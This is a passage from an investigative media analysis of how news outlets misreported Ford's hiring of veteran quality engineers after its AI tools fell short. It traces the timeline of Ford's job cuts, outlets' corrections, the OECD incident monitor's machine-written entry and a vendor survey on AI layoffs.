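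Other outlets used the phrase less ambiguously. Tarmac Life's *Ford Rehires 350 Veteran Engineers After AI Alone Fails* describes the group as "the experienced engineers it once let go". The Mary Sue's *Ford Is Quietly Rehiring Hundreds of Veteran Engineers* says that many of the engineers "had previously left", but also describes them as people Ford "had let go". Neither phrase includes a reason. Rosenholtz suggested one on Motor1, writing that Ford may have let staff go "in favor of using AI".

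Al Bawaba dropped the doubt and opened by saying that Ford, "trying to cut costs as companies do", decided to fire its "top safety and quality engineers" because it believed AI could do their job. The article cites Bloomberg for the rehiring but gives no source for the firing. It also adds the word "safety", whereas Ford's executives had spoken of design and quality. A few lines later it quotes Poon on engineers who "have been with us through many product cycles", which is an odd description if the company had just fired them.

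The description of Ziegler's FOX 2 Detroit article went furthest in implying that all 300 engineers had lost their jobs to AI and got them back. It says Ford hired them "after laying them off for AI", though the page title more carefully refers to "reported layoffs". One of the article's two sources is The Verge, and according to Carscoops' account of that report, the engineers had simply left. The mistake matters more because readers elsewhere would expect a station in Ford's home region to know the company well.

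"Replaced" is harder to judge than "fired", because AI can replace a task or a person. Politis' *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Checks Fall Short* describes AI systems "introduced to replace human inspection", which is a task. If a camera takes over checking a connector, that description is true whether the worker who used to check it moves to another station, retires or loses the job. The Tom's Guide headline said Ford had "replaced hundreds of engineers with AI", which can only refer to replacing people.

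The body of the Tom's Guide article mentions layoffs in its opening, which is about waking to news of job cuts, and again where the writer compares Ford with other companies that rehired their "formerly laid-off employees". The paragraphs in between, which quote Ford's executives, do not mention any dismissals at Ford. The writer seems to have fitted Ford into a familiar kind of story.

Black Enterprise was less misleading. Hill followed the BBC and wrote of veterans who had left, and the headline on the page, "AI Fails To Rise To The Occasion As Ford Rehires 300 Veteran Engineers", does not claim they were dismissed. Only the page title has engineers "Replaced By AI". Readers who opened the article got a reasonable account of why the engineers were gone, but those who saw only the title in search results did not. The description is also accurate on this point. It mentions AI falling short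 on quality inspections but not anyone losing a job.

Similarly, AfroTech's web address contains the words "replaced by AI", but the article reports Poon's admission that the engineers had left before Ford could use their insights. Publishers often create an address from an early headline, so the phrase may be a leftover. AfroTech also reported that Ford had replaced many senior leaders, which is true but had nothing to do with AI.

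### How three years became a quick reversal

Some retellings left out the three years, either by choice or by oversight. CBT News, Tarmac Life, GoAuto and CarExpert's *Ford turns back to veteran engineers after AI falls short on quality* all kept the period. These four articles are short, so lack of space is a poor excuse for omitting it elsewhere.

Much of the distortion came from the words "just" and "now", which made three years of hiring sound as recent as the announcement. The Mary Sue opened by saying that Ford "just brought back" more than 300 engineers, although it mentioned the three years further down. Tom's Guide wrote in its headline that "now it's bringing them back", and Al Bawaba wrote that Ford "has now rehired" them.

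Al Bawaba also embedded a post by Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The post, dated 29 June, begins "JUST IN" and says in the present tense that Ford "rehires more than 300 veteran human engineers". Ford had held the press call five days earlier and made the first of the hires about three years earlier. The post doesn't mention firing, but it presents a gradual change in staffing as a decision made that day.

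Boing Boing made Ford seem to reverse itself quickly by pairing two facts. Last year, it wrote, Farley said that AI would eliminate half of white-collar jobs, and this year Ford brought back 350 veteran engineers. Farley was making a forecast about office work in general, but placed directly before the hiring, his remark looks like a plan that Ford carried out and had to abandon within a year.

Al Bawaba linked Farley's remark to the rehiring more closely. It quoted him as saying that AI "will leave a lot of white collar people behind" and then wrote that Ford had rehired "those white collar people". The word "those" implies that the unspecified office workers in Farley's remark were Ford's own engineers.

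Tom's Guide, AfroTech and Bradley all quoted Galhotra's statement on the October 2025 earnings call about deploying AI "across the entire industrial system", and they gave no earlier date for Ford's use of AI. The quotation is genuine and appears in a public transcript. But without mention of the three years of hiring, Ford seems to have started using AI in October 2025, when most of the specialists had already been hired.

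The false timing makes the firing claim easier to believe. Over three years, people retire, change employers and accept promotions, and a large company is always hiring. If engineers leave and return within a few months, the obvious explanation is that the company fired them en masse and then reversed its decision.

### How hires and promotions became rehires

Several outlets described all the engineers as rehired in the headline or the line under it, though their articles correctly included new hires. Stan wrote on The Next Web that the engineers were "rehired, newly hired, or promoted", but the headline reads that Ford "rehired 350". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* has "around 350 hires, new or rehires" in the text. Carscoops reported that Ford had to "hire, promote, and bring back" more than 350, but the line under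 its headline reads that Ford "had to rehire over 350 engineers".

"Rehired" probably appeared in headlines partly because "hired, promoted or brought back" is too long for one. It is also the most newsworthy of the three. "Added" is just as short and would have been correct for all the engineers. Rogelberg's Fortune headline uses "hired", which is wrong for any engineers who were promoted but doesn't imply that the whole group had once left Ford.

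The same confusion appears within one sentence of Wilson's *Iconic American Company Re-Hires Humans After AI Wasn’t Up To Their Jobs*, published by The Daily Wire, which says Ford "rehired" more than 300 inspectors, "including former Ford employees and engineers from other automotive suppliers". Ford could not have rehired a supplier's engineer who had never worked for it. Wilson correctly reported where the hires came from and kept the three years, so a careful reader could still work out what had happened.

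The claim that Ford fired the engineers depends on all 350 having come back. If they did, all 350 must have left earlier, and readers will want to know why. If the group also includes promoted staff and people from suppliers, there were not 350 departures to explain. Ford could not have fired an engineer it promoted in 2024, and it could recruit from a supplier without firing anyone.

### How the cost of poor quality became the cost of AI

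CarExpert, citing Bloomberg, reported that "long-running quality issues" had cost Ford billions of dollars in warranty claims and recalls. Tarmac Life gave the same account. Both said Ford added the veteran engineers to help deal with these existing problems.

In CarExpert's account, Ford used AI to try to fix existing quality problems, with disappointing results. Bradley reversed cause and effect on BGR, writing that replacing human inspectors with AI "led to an inferior product, which Bloomberg says cost the company billions". His wording makes AI the cause of the poor quality and attributes the billions to the inferior product.

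Bradley's version does not fit his own chronology. Ford's warranty bill was already in the billions for 2023, two years before the earnings call where he says the company announced its move to AI. The executives quoted from the press call did not estimate the cost of the AI tools' failure. Overreliance on AI may well have let some defects through and added to the bill, but nobody has published an estimate of how many.

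A milder form of the same change was common. Poon said that AI had not produced the high-quality product Ford expected, meaning that it did not help enough. Carscoops wrote that using AI poorly, while undervaluing experienced engineers, "actually dragged quality down". In CNBC TV18's headline, which is on the OECD's list, Ford admits that overreliance on AI "hurt vehicle quality". Both claims go further than Poon's quoted remarks, though they might be true, because a company that trusts a weak tool may check less carefully by other means.

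### Poon's remark and the factory cameras

Poon admitted that Ford had made a mistake about AI and design requirements, but several retellings present his sentence as a judgment on the cameras in Ford's factories.

Al Bawaba has the clearest example. It described the system "which Ford wanted to replace humans with" as 900 AI-powered cameras. Its next paragraph began by saying that "the system didn't match up to human talent", then used Poon's sentence about design requirements as proof. Bradley also put the 900 cameras just before Poon's sentence. Tom's Guide did not print that sentence, but it followed the cameras with the claim that "those efforts fell short of expectations" and cited Poon's remarks about training the tools.

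The technology makes this reading unlikely. Written design requirements, such as how much load a bracket must carry, matter to a tool that helps engineers draw or check the bracket months or years before it is made. They would be of no use to a camera that passes or fails a finished assembly.

Galhotra's complaint about "automated quality systems" could include the cameras, so the outlets may have been right to connect them with Ford's disappointment, but they were wrong to use Poon's sentence as evidence. Ford also kept adding cameras, so it probably didn't consider them a failure.

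The specialists review designs, which no camera does. But cameras make the firing story easier to believe than design software would, because people can picture a camera replacing a worker who inspects parts. The story's numbers also appear to match, with 900 cameras added and 300 inspectors let go.

### Wording that invited these readings

The retellings had some basis in Galhotra's own words. Most people would take his statement "We brought back technical specialists" to mean that all of the specialists had worked for Ford before. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East printed the quotation in the same article as its own phrase "new or rehires", so its readers could see that the remark did not apply to everyone Ford hired. Shorter articles printed the quotation without any such qualification.

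Bloomberg's headline was "Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors After AI Fell Short". "Rehiring" implies that the whole group had worked at Ford before, "quality inspectors" suggests work that a camera could do, and "after" can be taken to mean that AI had held their jobs in the meantime. But "has been rehiring" accurately conveys that the hiring had gone on for a while. Bloomberg Law, a sister service, ran a headline the same day that lacked this sense of duration, in which AI "hiccups" push Ford "to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Inspectors".

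The Verge's headline mentioned only "former engineers", so a writer who did not read the article could not tell that former engineers were just part of the group. Bloomberg's articles are mostly behind a paywall, so some writers may have relied on headlines and summaries.

Poon also didn't say why the earlier engineers had left, which was a larger gap. If Ford had said how many retired, resigned or lost their jobs, the claim that it had fired them would have been much harder to make. Writers instead had engineers leaving for unexplained reasons, a new technology and engineers returning, at a time when other companies were openly cutting jobs because of AI.

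They could also point to real job cuts. Stan went straight from Poon's vagueness about the departures to Ford's cuts, which invites readers to connect the two. In June 2023, around the time it began hiring specialists, Ford told several hundred engineers and other salaried staff that it was eliminating their jobs. Michigan Public's *Ford cutting several hundred white-collar jobs to reduce cost* (2023) reported that the cuts were meant to save money during the move to electric vehicles. Anyone who remembered that Ford had dismissed engineers, but not why, could easily have assumed AI was the reason.

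## What Ford's job cuts show about the layoff claim

Ford dismissed engineers more than once in the years before it told reporters about the technical specialists. The dispute is over the reason. Ford publicly attributed the cuts to costs, bureaucracy, mismatched skills and the move to electric vehicles, not to AI.

The table shows eight rounds of salaried job cuts and buyouts on the same timeline as Ford's AI tools and its hiring of the specialists. Agency workers are contract staff.

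| Date | Cuts and buyouts | Reason Ford gave | AI tools and specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to August 2019 | About 7,000 salaried jobs worldwide, many in management | Bureaucracy, slow decisions, costs | – |
| 2020 | September: early retirement offers to cut 1,400 US salaried jobs | Restructuring | IBM begins working with Ford |
| 2021 | August: buyouts to cut about 1,000 US salaried jobs in undisclosed teams | Matching skills to business priorities | MAIVS or a predecessor in use by this year |
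| April 2022 | 350 salaried and 230 agency jobs in US engineering | "Critical skills" | – |
| August 2022 | 2,000 salaried and 1,000 agency jobs, combustion engineers among them | Costs, electric vehicles | – |
| February 2023 | 3,800 jobs in Europe over three years, 2,800 of them in engineering | Electric powertrains, simpler vehicles, costs | – |
| June 2023 | Several hundred salaried jobs, mostly in engineering | Costs, electric vehicles | Hiring of specialists begins around this time |
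| December 2024 | – | – | AiTriz arrives |
| May 2025 | About 350 vehicle software jobs | Efficiency, the right skills | – |
| October 2025 | – | – | Ford reports 900 added AI cameras |
| June 2026 | – | – | Ford says it has added 300 to 350 specialists |

### Retirements and buyouts

The largest round of job cuts was due to end in August 2019, before IBM began working with Ford. Jim Hackett, then chief executive, explained the cuts in a letter to staff that May, which The Auto Channel's *Ford Fires 7000 Employees* (2019) printed in full. He wrote that Ford had to "reduce bureaucracy, empower managers, speed decision making" and cut costs. He expected to save about $600 million a year and shrink the management structure by close to 20%. About 2,400 of the lost jobs were in North America, and 1,500 people were to leave through a voluntary buyout.

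New technology was part of the explanation for the job cuts. Ford was trimming expenses to prepare for autonomous and electric vehicles, according to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2020). Ford wanted to sell this technology in its cars, not use it to do the work of the people who left.

The September 2020 offer is more relevant to the loss of experience, because it went only to US salaried staff who would be eligible to retire by the end of the year. Those are mostly a company's longest-serving people. Ford expected most of the reductions around Dearborn, Michigan, where it has its headquarters and large engineering operations. The offer excluded IT workers and the staff rolling out new vehicles. Galhotra, the executive who presented the offer to employees, told reporters six years later that Ford had "brought back technical specialists".

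Steven Penkevich left Ford that December, at 59, after 36 years of developing engines. He said in Fox Business' *Gas engines, and the people behind them, are cast aside* (2021) that he took early retirement because the interesting work had moved to electric vehicles and he had come to feel he was "on a maintenance crew". The timing fits the September offer, although the article does not mention the offer. According to the business school IMD, many of Ford's engine engineers felt marginalised once the company began shifting its spending to electric vehicles in the late 2010s.

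Lem Yeung, whose case appeared in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, was a 30-year Ford engineer and eligible for a retirement package in 2021. In August of that year, Ford was offering a "voluntary separation" to salaried staff in selected teams, hoping to cut about 1,000 positions, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Ford offers buyouts to 1,000 salaried employees in select skill teams* (2021). Ford did not say which teams, so only the timing links the offer to Yeung. But his case shows how a company can lose decades of knowledge without dismissing anyone, when some of the people closest to retirement accept money to leave.

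This would also fit Poon's remark that veterans had left before Ford could use what they knew, but it does not show how many left this way.

### Dismissals of engineers

From 2022, Ford turned to compulsory job cuts, and a large share of them affected engineers. In April 2022 it cut 350 salaried and 230 agency positions in what it called "select U.S. engineering teams" and reassigned others, according to the Detroit television station WXYZ. International Business Times (2022) linked the cuts to Ford's decision to run its electric and combustion businesses separately.

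The August 2022 round was much bigger. A spokesman said it reached every area of the company, including the large workforce of combustion engineers (Krisher, 2022, *Ford is cutting 3,000 jobs in bid to lower costs*, Associated Press). A month earlier, Farley had told investors, "We have skills that don't work anymore." Ford was also trying to cut $3 billion a year from the structural costs of its combustion vehicles by 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Ford cutting 3,000 white-collar jobs, many in Michigan*.

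Later accounts sometimes inflate this round. In June 2023 Michigan Public carried a recap that said Ford had let go 3,000 white-collar workers and another 1,000 contractors. Ford's statement at the time of the cuts, which TV20 Detroit printed, gives about 2,000 salaried employees and about 1,000 agency workers, so the 3,000 already includes the contractors.

In early 2023 Farley complained in a radio interview that Ford needed "25% more engineers to do the same work statements as our competitors". *Ford's CEO is the new face of a more 'efficient' corporate America* (Bove, 2023) quoted the remark from a Bloomberg report. His remedy was to simplify the vehicles and the way Ford developed them. He had just told investors that Ford had designed the electric Mustang Mach-E with 1.6 kilometres of unnecessary wiring, which made each car 70 pounds heavier. A good design review ought to catch that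 sort of waste, and within months Ford began adding specialists to run such reviews. Farley apparently thought that Ford employed too many engineers and also that it did too little good engineering, which are compatible complaints.

The deepest documented cut to engineering was in Europe. Ford (2023) planned to remove 2,800 engineering jobs there by 2025 and keep about 3,400, a reduction of roughly 45%. It cited the move to fully electric powertrains and less complex vehicles, and aimed to make the cuts through voluntary programmes. None of the retellings compared earlier is based on this plan, though it fits the story of a carmaker cutting engineers better than anything Ford did in the United States.

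Ford then cut jobs in North America in June 2023. Ford spokesman T.R. Reid would not say how many, but he said most were in engineering and the cuts were much smaller than the previous summer's. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Ford planned to cut at least 1,000 salaried and contract workers, according to *Ford confirms US job cuts* (Roberts, 2023). Ford was still hiring in some areas, such as software development.

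Two years later, in May 2025, Ford also cut nearly 350 jobs in the United States and Canada from its connected-vehicle software team, about 5% of that team, according to Highways News' *Ford cuts 350 vehicle software jobs 'to boost efficiency'*. Ford Authority (2025) obtained an internal letter about the changes, in which a manager wrote of "ensuring we have the right skills in place for our future goals". The site had also reported that Ford was merging two projects for its vehicles' electronic architecture, which could have left the company with more programmers than it needed.

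Ford cut 350 salaried engineering jobs in April 2022 and 350 software jobs in May 2025, and had added 350 specialists by June 2026. The repeated number appears to be a coincidence, and nothing in the accounts of the two cuts connects them with the specialists. But a reader who saw two of the figures might easily suppose that Ford had dismissed and rehired the same 350 people.

The number of specialists is also far smaller than the number of jobs Ford cut. Leaving out Europe and agency workers, Ford's targets and announcements from 2019 to 2025 add up to roughly 8,000 salaried jobs, nearly all in North America. Even if all 350 specialists had been returning employees, they would be fewer than one in twenty of the people who left. The share among engineers alone would be higher, because many of the lost jobs were in other fields, but adding the specialists still did not reverse Ford's job cuts.

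### The order of events

The claim "replaced by AI, then quickly rehired" is true only if Ford had AI that could do some of the engineers' work, dismissed them because of it, and soon rehired the same people.

The 2019 cuts don't support the layoff claim, because no report places AI inspection or AI design tools at Ford that early. Carscoops used these cuts in its September 2026 headline, which said Ford had cut 7,000 jobs and was now paying to get the experience back. That version fits the dates well, but the reversal took about four years to begin, and the account doesn't depend on AI.

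The cuts of 2022 and 2023 fit the claim better, because Ford was already using AI cameras in its plants. But those cameras check assembled parts, and Ford was dismissing engineers and office staff. A tool that helps design parts would be more likely to replace an engineer, and Poon did admit to trusting AI too much in design. Nobody has published the date when Ford began using AI for that purpose. If it was 2021, managers could have had the tool in mind when they made most of the engineering cuts, but if it was 2024, nearly all of those cuts had already happened. The timeline therefore doesn't rule out AI layoffs, but it doesn't support the claim either.

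The word "quickly" is easier to test. The shortest plausible gap is about ten months, from the dismissals of August 2022 to the arrival of the first specialists in mid-2023. An individual engineer could have lost a job and come back in that time. But "quickly" is wrong for the group as a whole, because Ford took three years to assemble it.

A further problem with Bradley's version on BGR is that it covers October 2025 to June 2026, when none of the eight rounds of job cuts took place. The last round before October 2025 affected programmers.

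Ford was also cutting jobs while it was hiring. In June 2023, around when it began looking for specialists, it told engineers that their jobs were gone. It cut the software jobs about two thirds of the way through the hiring period. If Ford had been reversing its layoffs, one would expect the cuts to stop before the hiring started. Reid had described a more ordinary pattern in August 2022, saying that companies commonly add people where they need them and cut jobs elsewhere.

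### The best case for the layoff reading

The claim that Ford had made AI layoffs rested on more than a careless reading of "left". Ford had dismissed engineers while it was installing AI cameras. Galhotra said the company had relied "more and more" on automated quality systems, and Solis's *Ford Values Human Expertise Over Machines* took this as a sign that an aggressive AI strategy had backfired. Poon admitted that Ford had expected too much of AI and had lost people whose knowledge it needed. HRreview presented these admissions together as a change of course by a company that had meant to depend less on people.

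In July 2025, Farley said at the Aspen Ideas Festival that AI would "replace literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S.", according to IB Madison's *GM, Ford and Stellantis cut more than 20,000 jobs*. An executive who believes this has a motive to cut office jobs in advance, and Farley had been saying since 2022 that Ford employed too many people.

Ford's stated reasons do not exclude AI either. A company that dismisses an engineer to save money, because its managers expect software to cover the work, can truthfully cite cost without mentioning the software. Phrases such as "critical skills" and "operating efficiently" are vague enough to fit almost any motive. In May 2026, Ford declined to comment when a reporter asked about the shrinking white-collar workforce, according to CNBC's *Detroit automakers have cut over 20,000 U.S. salaried jobs as AI looms* (2026).

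This case justifies asking Ford whether AI played a part in the cuts, but it doesn't settle the question. The forecast is the weakest evidence. Farley made it two years after the specialists began to arrive and after every round in the table, so it cannot show what Ford was thinking when it cut jobs in 2022. He was also talking about the whole US economy. In September 2026 he was more specific, naming people who do spreadsheets in finance, call-centre staff and entry-level programmers, according to *Ford CEO sees blue-collar workers using AI as a 'companion'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Veteran engineers who review the design of a tailgate do very different work. The entry-level programmers are closer to the software team that Ford cut in 2025, which makes that round the most plausible place to look for an AI layoff. But that team wrote vehicle software and the retellings are about quality engineers,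 so it would still not be the layoff in the story.

Coverage of CNBC's article also shows how quickly a suspicion about AI can become a firm claim. According to The Next Web (2026), CNBC used public filings and employment data to find that General Motors, Ford and Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, together had over 20,000 fewer US salaried jobs than at their recent peaks, a fall of 19%. That fall includes people who retired or resigned, not just those who were dismissed. CBT News wrote that AI was accelerating reductions that had begun years before the technology emerged. RetailWire's *Detroit Automakers Have Slashed Nearly 20% of Workforce Recently* described many of the job losses as layoffs that people blamed on technology, especially AI.

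*Detroit Automakers Cut 20,000 White-Collar Jobs Due to AI-Driven Automation* (2026), another entry in the OECD's incident database, uses the strongest wording, saying the cuts are "directly linked" to AI. A machine wrote the summary, and the OECD adds that the entry does not represent its official views, so it is very weak evidence about Ford. It does show that the idea of AI layoffs in Detroit was circulating in May 2026, about six weeks before the press call, when many journalists would have been ready to recognise another example.

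The best-documented link between AI and job cuts in that coverage is at General Motors, which dismissed 500 to 600 IT workers in May 2026 while hiring for 250 AI roles. Other carmakers added staff, and IB Madison reports that Toyota's white-collar workforce in America grew by 31%. Toyota could buy AI tools as easily as Ford could, so the availability of those tools alone does not explain why Detroit's carmakers have fewer office workers.

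### What is missing

Showing that Ford made AI layoffs would require evidence of why a particular employee was dismissed, such as an internal memo that linked a job cut to expected savings from AI, a manager's account of the decision, or testimony from an engineer whose work was given to a new tool. None of the articles that describe the engineers as fired, laid off or replaced contains such evidence.

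The other gap is that neither Rogelberg nor anyone else has reported how the returning engineers had left Ford. An engineer who took early retirement in 2020, one who resigned to join a supplier in 2021 and one whom Ford dismissed in August 2022 could all have returned by 2026, but only the last would have been "fired". Even that dismissal would count as an AI layoff only if AI had been the reason for it.

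The claim that Ford dismissed engineers because of AI is unsupported, but these gaps do not prove it false. Ford has not published a full account of its decisions, and employers rarely do. A single good document could change this finding.

Ford did dismiss engineers, and it confirmed this in 2022 and again in 2023. But the claims that it rehired all 350 specialists and that it did so quickly are false.

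## Corrections and later uses of the story

Few outlets are known to have changed their articles after publishing the claim that Ford fired engineers in favor of AI. Motor1 revised its story after hearing from Ford but left the claim in place.

### Updates at Motor1 and Fortune

On 2 July 2026 Rosenholtz added Ford's written statement near the top of his Motor1 article. Motor1 said in a note that it had changed the story and headline because of "new details provided by the automaker". The article's web address contains the words "humans better than AI inspectors", which probably come from an earlier headline.

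In the statement, Ford said it had added the specialists through promotions or new talent. But Motor1 still wrote under the headline that Ford "had to rehire over 300 engineers", and in a summary box above the statement that it "rehired 350 engineers". Rosenholtz also kept his suggestion that Ford may have let employees go in favour of AI. The article therefore gave three incompatible accounts of the same people. Motor1 called the change an update, a label that doesn't indicate an error.

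Ford gave the site little reason to go further. In its statement, the company described how it added specialists but did not deny dismissing people because of AI. The statement therefore conflicted with the article over "rehired" but not over the suspected layoffs.

Fortune also updated its article. A note at the end mentions "additional context from a Ford representative" but gives no date or list of changes. The additions are probably the passages credited to an unnamed representative, including one in which Ford insisted that AI was very important to its quality gains. Rogelberg had not written that Ford fired engineers, so that claim did not need removing. The update did not correct the article's doubtful figure for Ford's warranty and material costs in 2026.

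### Articles without corrections

BGR had not corrected Bradley's article by 7 July, the day after publication, and the page's description still contained the firing claim. The site may have changed the page later.

FOX 2 Detroit had longer to make a correction, but on 27 July, nearly four weeks after publication, Ziegler's article (page title *Ford AI challenges*) still carried the words "after AI layoffs" with no correction note. The body of the article gives no evidence of layoffs. It quotes Poon's admission twice, once with the word "adjusting", from The Verge, and once with "ingesting", from Bloomberg, and then quotes Ford's release. Layoffs are mentioned only in the titles and in the introduction to a video in which a guest from another company discusses the news, so the phrase may have started with the television segment rather than the article.

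At Black Enterprise, the page data for Hill's article, with its misleading page title, show no edit after the day of publication.

No fact-checking organisation appears to have examined the claim. In 2018 Snopes checked a similar one, that Ford was laying off workers because US tariffs on metals had cost it $1 billion. Ford's chief executive had given that figure, and the company was planning layoffs, but Ford said they were part of a reorganisation already under way. The 2026 story also rests on two facts, that Ford cut engineering jobs and that it was disappointed with its AI tools, but the causal link it draws between them is unproven. A fact-checker would have had less evidence this time, because Ford has not publicly said whether AI played any part in the cuts.

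### The OECD's incident entry

The story also appears in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a public database where the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects news reports of harm involving AI. According to the entry's machine-written summary, Ford "replaced experienced engineers with AI-driven quality control and diagnostic systems", which resulted in quality problems, 94 recalls and "safety incidents". Physical injury is among the harms listed.

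The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how such an entry comes about:

1. A news service groups articles about the same event.
2. Language models classify the event, and then each article, as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. In an incident, AI leads directly or indirectly to harm, such as injury or damage to property. In a hazard, it plausibly could.
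3. If the articles receive different labels, the event takes the most common one.
4. Another language model writes the title and summary from three articles, which the system selects by the ranking of their outlets.

The monitor rated seven articles about Ford as AI incidents and four as "complementary information". The published method does not define the second label, but in the explanations attached to the articles, it covers updates about AI that report no new harm. The table gives the reasons for all eleven ratings, including those for the news sites Breitbart and Internewscast and the car site AutoSpies.

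| Outlet | Rating | Reason in the machine-written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Complementary information | AI fell short of expectations but caused no harm |
| The Verge | Complementary information | Quality problems and recalls, but no harm to health, safety or rights |
| Business Insider | Complementary information | AI was part of a successful quality strategy |
| Internewscast | Complementary information | Tools missed defects, but the article reports no resulting harm |
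| Bloomberg Law | AI incident | Economic losses and quality problems |
| Inc. | AI incident | Defects harmed property and consumers |
| Breitbart | AI incident | Recalls and damage to consumer confidence |
| CNBC TV18 | AI incident | Defective vehicles |
| Gadget Review | AI incident | 94 recalls and fatal crashes |
| AutoSpies | AI incident | Design errors led to recalls |
| Neowin | AI incident | Financial harm and poor quality |

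Bloomberg, The Verge and Business Insider had all heard from Ford's executives, and the monitor rated none of their articles as an incident. It still labeled the story an incident because it rated enough articles from other outlets as one. Each article counts once, so a retelling affects the label as much as the first report it draws on.

The articles' content explains some of the disagreement. Gadget Review's article evidently covered BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, and fatal crashes that the US National Transportation Safety Board had investigated. BlueCruise helps drive a car and is not used to check parts or review designs. Those crashes are the most likely source of the "safety incidents" in the summary, although they have nothing to do with the specialists.

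The rest comes from how the models judged the articles. The explanations for The Verge and AutoSpies both mention recalls, but only the AutoSpies explanation describes them as harm that makes the event an incident. The models also classified only one of the Bloomberg and Bloomberg Law articles as an incident. The reasoning for the whole entry repeats the explanation for the Inc. article word for word, so the entry's classification as an incident seems to be based on that article alone.

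The label could reasonably apply if Ford relied on a weak AI check and let a defect through, because the OECD's definition includes indirect contributions to harm. The 94 recalls aren't evidence that this happened, since most were for older vehicles and none of Ford's quoted executives blamed a particular recall on an AI tool. The claim that Ford replaced its engineers is no better supported here than in the retellings.

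The OECD warns that the monitor's information "should not be reported as representing the official views of the OECD" or its member countries. It also says it does not independently verify the articles' claims. Despite these clear warnings, someone who reads the summary on an OECD website may still take it for an OECD finding.

Later corrections are unlikely to reach the entry. The monitor adds articles for up to four days after an event and generates the summary when it creates the entry. Ford's statement appeared on Motor1 a week after the first reports, and the OECD acknowledges that articles published after the four days are likely to end up under a separate event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) raises the same problem, noting that coverage can continue for months or years, so one incident may become several entries.

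This matters because researchers use the entries as data. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI failures, took 7,027 entries from the monitor and represented each by its first linked article. The study came out in March 2026, before the Ford story. A repeat of it now would probably use the Inc. article for Ford's case, because that article is first on the OECD's list. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, uses the monitor to track which themes the media cover. An inaccurate entry does less damage there, because a false claim that many outlets repeat is still part of that coverage.

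A wrong number about Ford once passed from news articles into a data source in a similar way. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that publishes monthly counts of US job cuts, included 20,000 cuts at Ford in a report because the press had given that number. Ford had announced 1,400, according to Fox Business' *Ford isn't cutting '20,000' jobs, a number cited in Challenger report*. Ford said it would ask the firm for a correction, but it is not known to have asked the OECD for one.

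### Ford as an example beside Klarna

Other writers soon used Ford to argue that companies were regretting replacing people with AI. Sellers (2026), in *Ford's 'gray beard' rehire is a warning shot for AI-first workforces*, presented the hiring to human resources managers as a sign of "a wider reckoning". The Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore called Ford just the latest company to backtrack. It left open how much AI had contributed to Ford's recalls, but described the "U-turn" as an apparent attempt to repair the damage.

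The firing claim was still circulating in August. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, wrote that Ford had "let go of the veteran engineers" and in June "put 350 of them back on quality". A few paragraphs later he described the 350 as "some former employees", which contradicts his opening. His page title, "Companies Are Rehiring the Workers They Replaced With AI", is accurate only if the opening version is true.

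Tom's Guide and Il Sole 24 Ore compared Ford with Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In 2024 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said a chatbot was handling the work of 700 customer service representatives. The company began adding human staff again in 2025. Its workforce had fallen from 5,500 to 3,400, according to Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026).

Klarna is a much better example than Ford of a company changing its mind about replacing people with AI. Klarna's chief executive named and quantified the work that AI had taken over before the company started looking for people again, whereas Ford's executives never identified an engineering job that AI had taken over.

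Klarna's case does not show a company laying people off because of AI and then rehiring them. Siemiatkowski said in late 2024 that Klarna had largely stopped hiring and was shrinking as staff left. AI can reduce a workforce in this way without any layoffs. Tom's Guide introduced Klarna as another company that had rehired "its formerly laid-off employees", but reported only that Klarna was "restaffing humans", who could all have been new hires.

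### The Careerminds survey

Tom's Guide also cited a survey by Careerminds to show that such reversals are common. Of the companies that had made AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had rehired for between a quarter and half of the roles they cut, and 35.6% for more than half.

Careerminds ran its survey from 12 to 14 February 2026, according to HCL Review's *1 in 3 Organizations Rehire for More than HALF of AI-Led Layoffs*. The 600 respondents were human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous twelve months, so the survey excluded companies that had adopted AI without cutting jobs. Its results therefore cannot show how often AI leads to layoffs in the economy as a whole. Careerminds did not explain how it recruited the respondents or how large their companies were.

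Careerminds, the survey's sponsor, also has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells outplacement, the support employers buy for people they dismiss, and its report ends by promoting its workforce planning software. The survey's message that employers cut jobs without understanding their staff's skills could help sell that software. This doesn't make the answers false, but it is a reason to check the questionnaire, which the report does not include.

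Even if the percentages are accurate, they count roles, not people. A company that dismisses one customer service agent and later hires another has refilled a role without rehiring anyone. Careerminds blurred this difference by putting figures about "previously eliminated roles" under the heading "Most organizations rehire laid-off employees within 6 months". Tom's Guide kept the word "roles" when it cited the statistics, but used the statistics to support a claim about former employees. Galhotra's remark that Ford "brought back" specialists can cause the same confusion.

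The results on rehiring speed are even less useful for judging Ford. Only 2.1% of companies took more than a year to rehire, but the survey was limited to people who had made layoffs in the past year, so most of those companies had not yet had time to take longer. A hiring programme spread over three years, like Ford's, would hardly show up in such a survey.

Another of the report's headings wrongly states that 75% of organisations found that AI redundancies "cost more than they saved". In the figures below it, 30.9% lost money and 42.4% broke even. The total comes close to 75% only if the companies that broke even are counted as having lost money.

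Data on individual employees are better for showing who comes back. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reported on an analysis of 2.4 million employees by Visier, a workplace data company, which found that companies were more often rehiring people they had laid off. Andrea Derler of Visier warned that AI can be a "very convenient explanation for layoffs". In the Careerminds survey, 78.8% of respondents attributed layoffs to technological advances such as AI. If Derler is right, some of those layoffs had other causes, and later hiring for the same roles would be weak evidence that AI had failed.

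### The figure of 3,800 layoffs

Some later versions added details that made the firing story look better documented. The business site FourWeekMBA reported 3,800 layoffs at Ford in 2024. Ford did announce 3,800 job cuts, but on 14 February 2023 and all in Europe.

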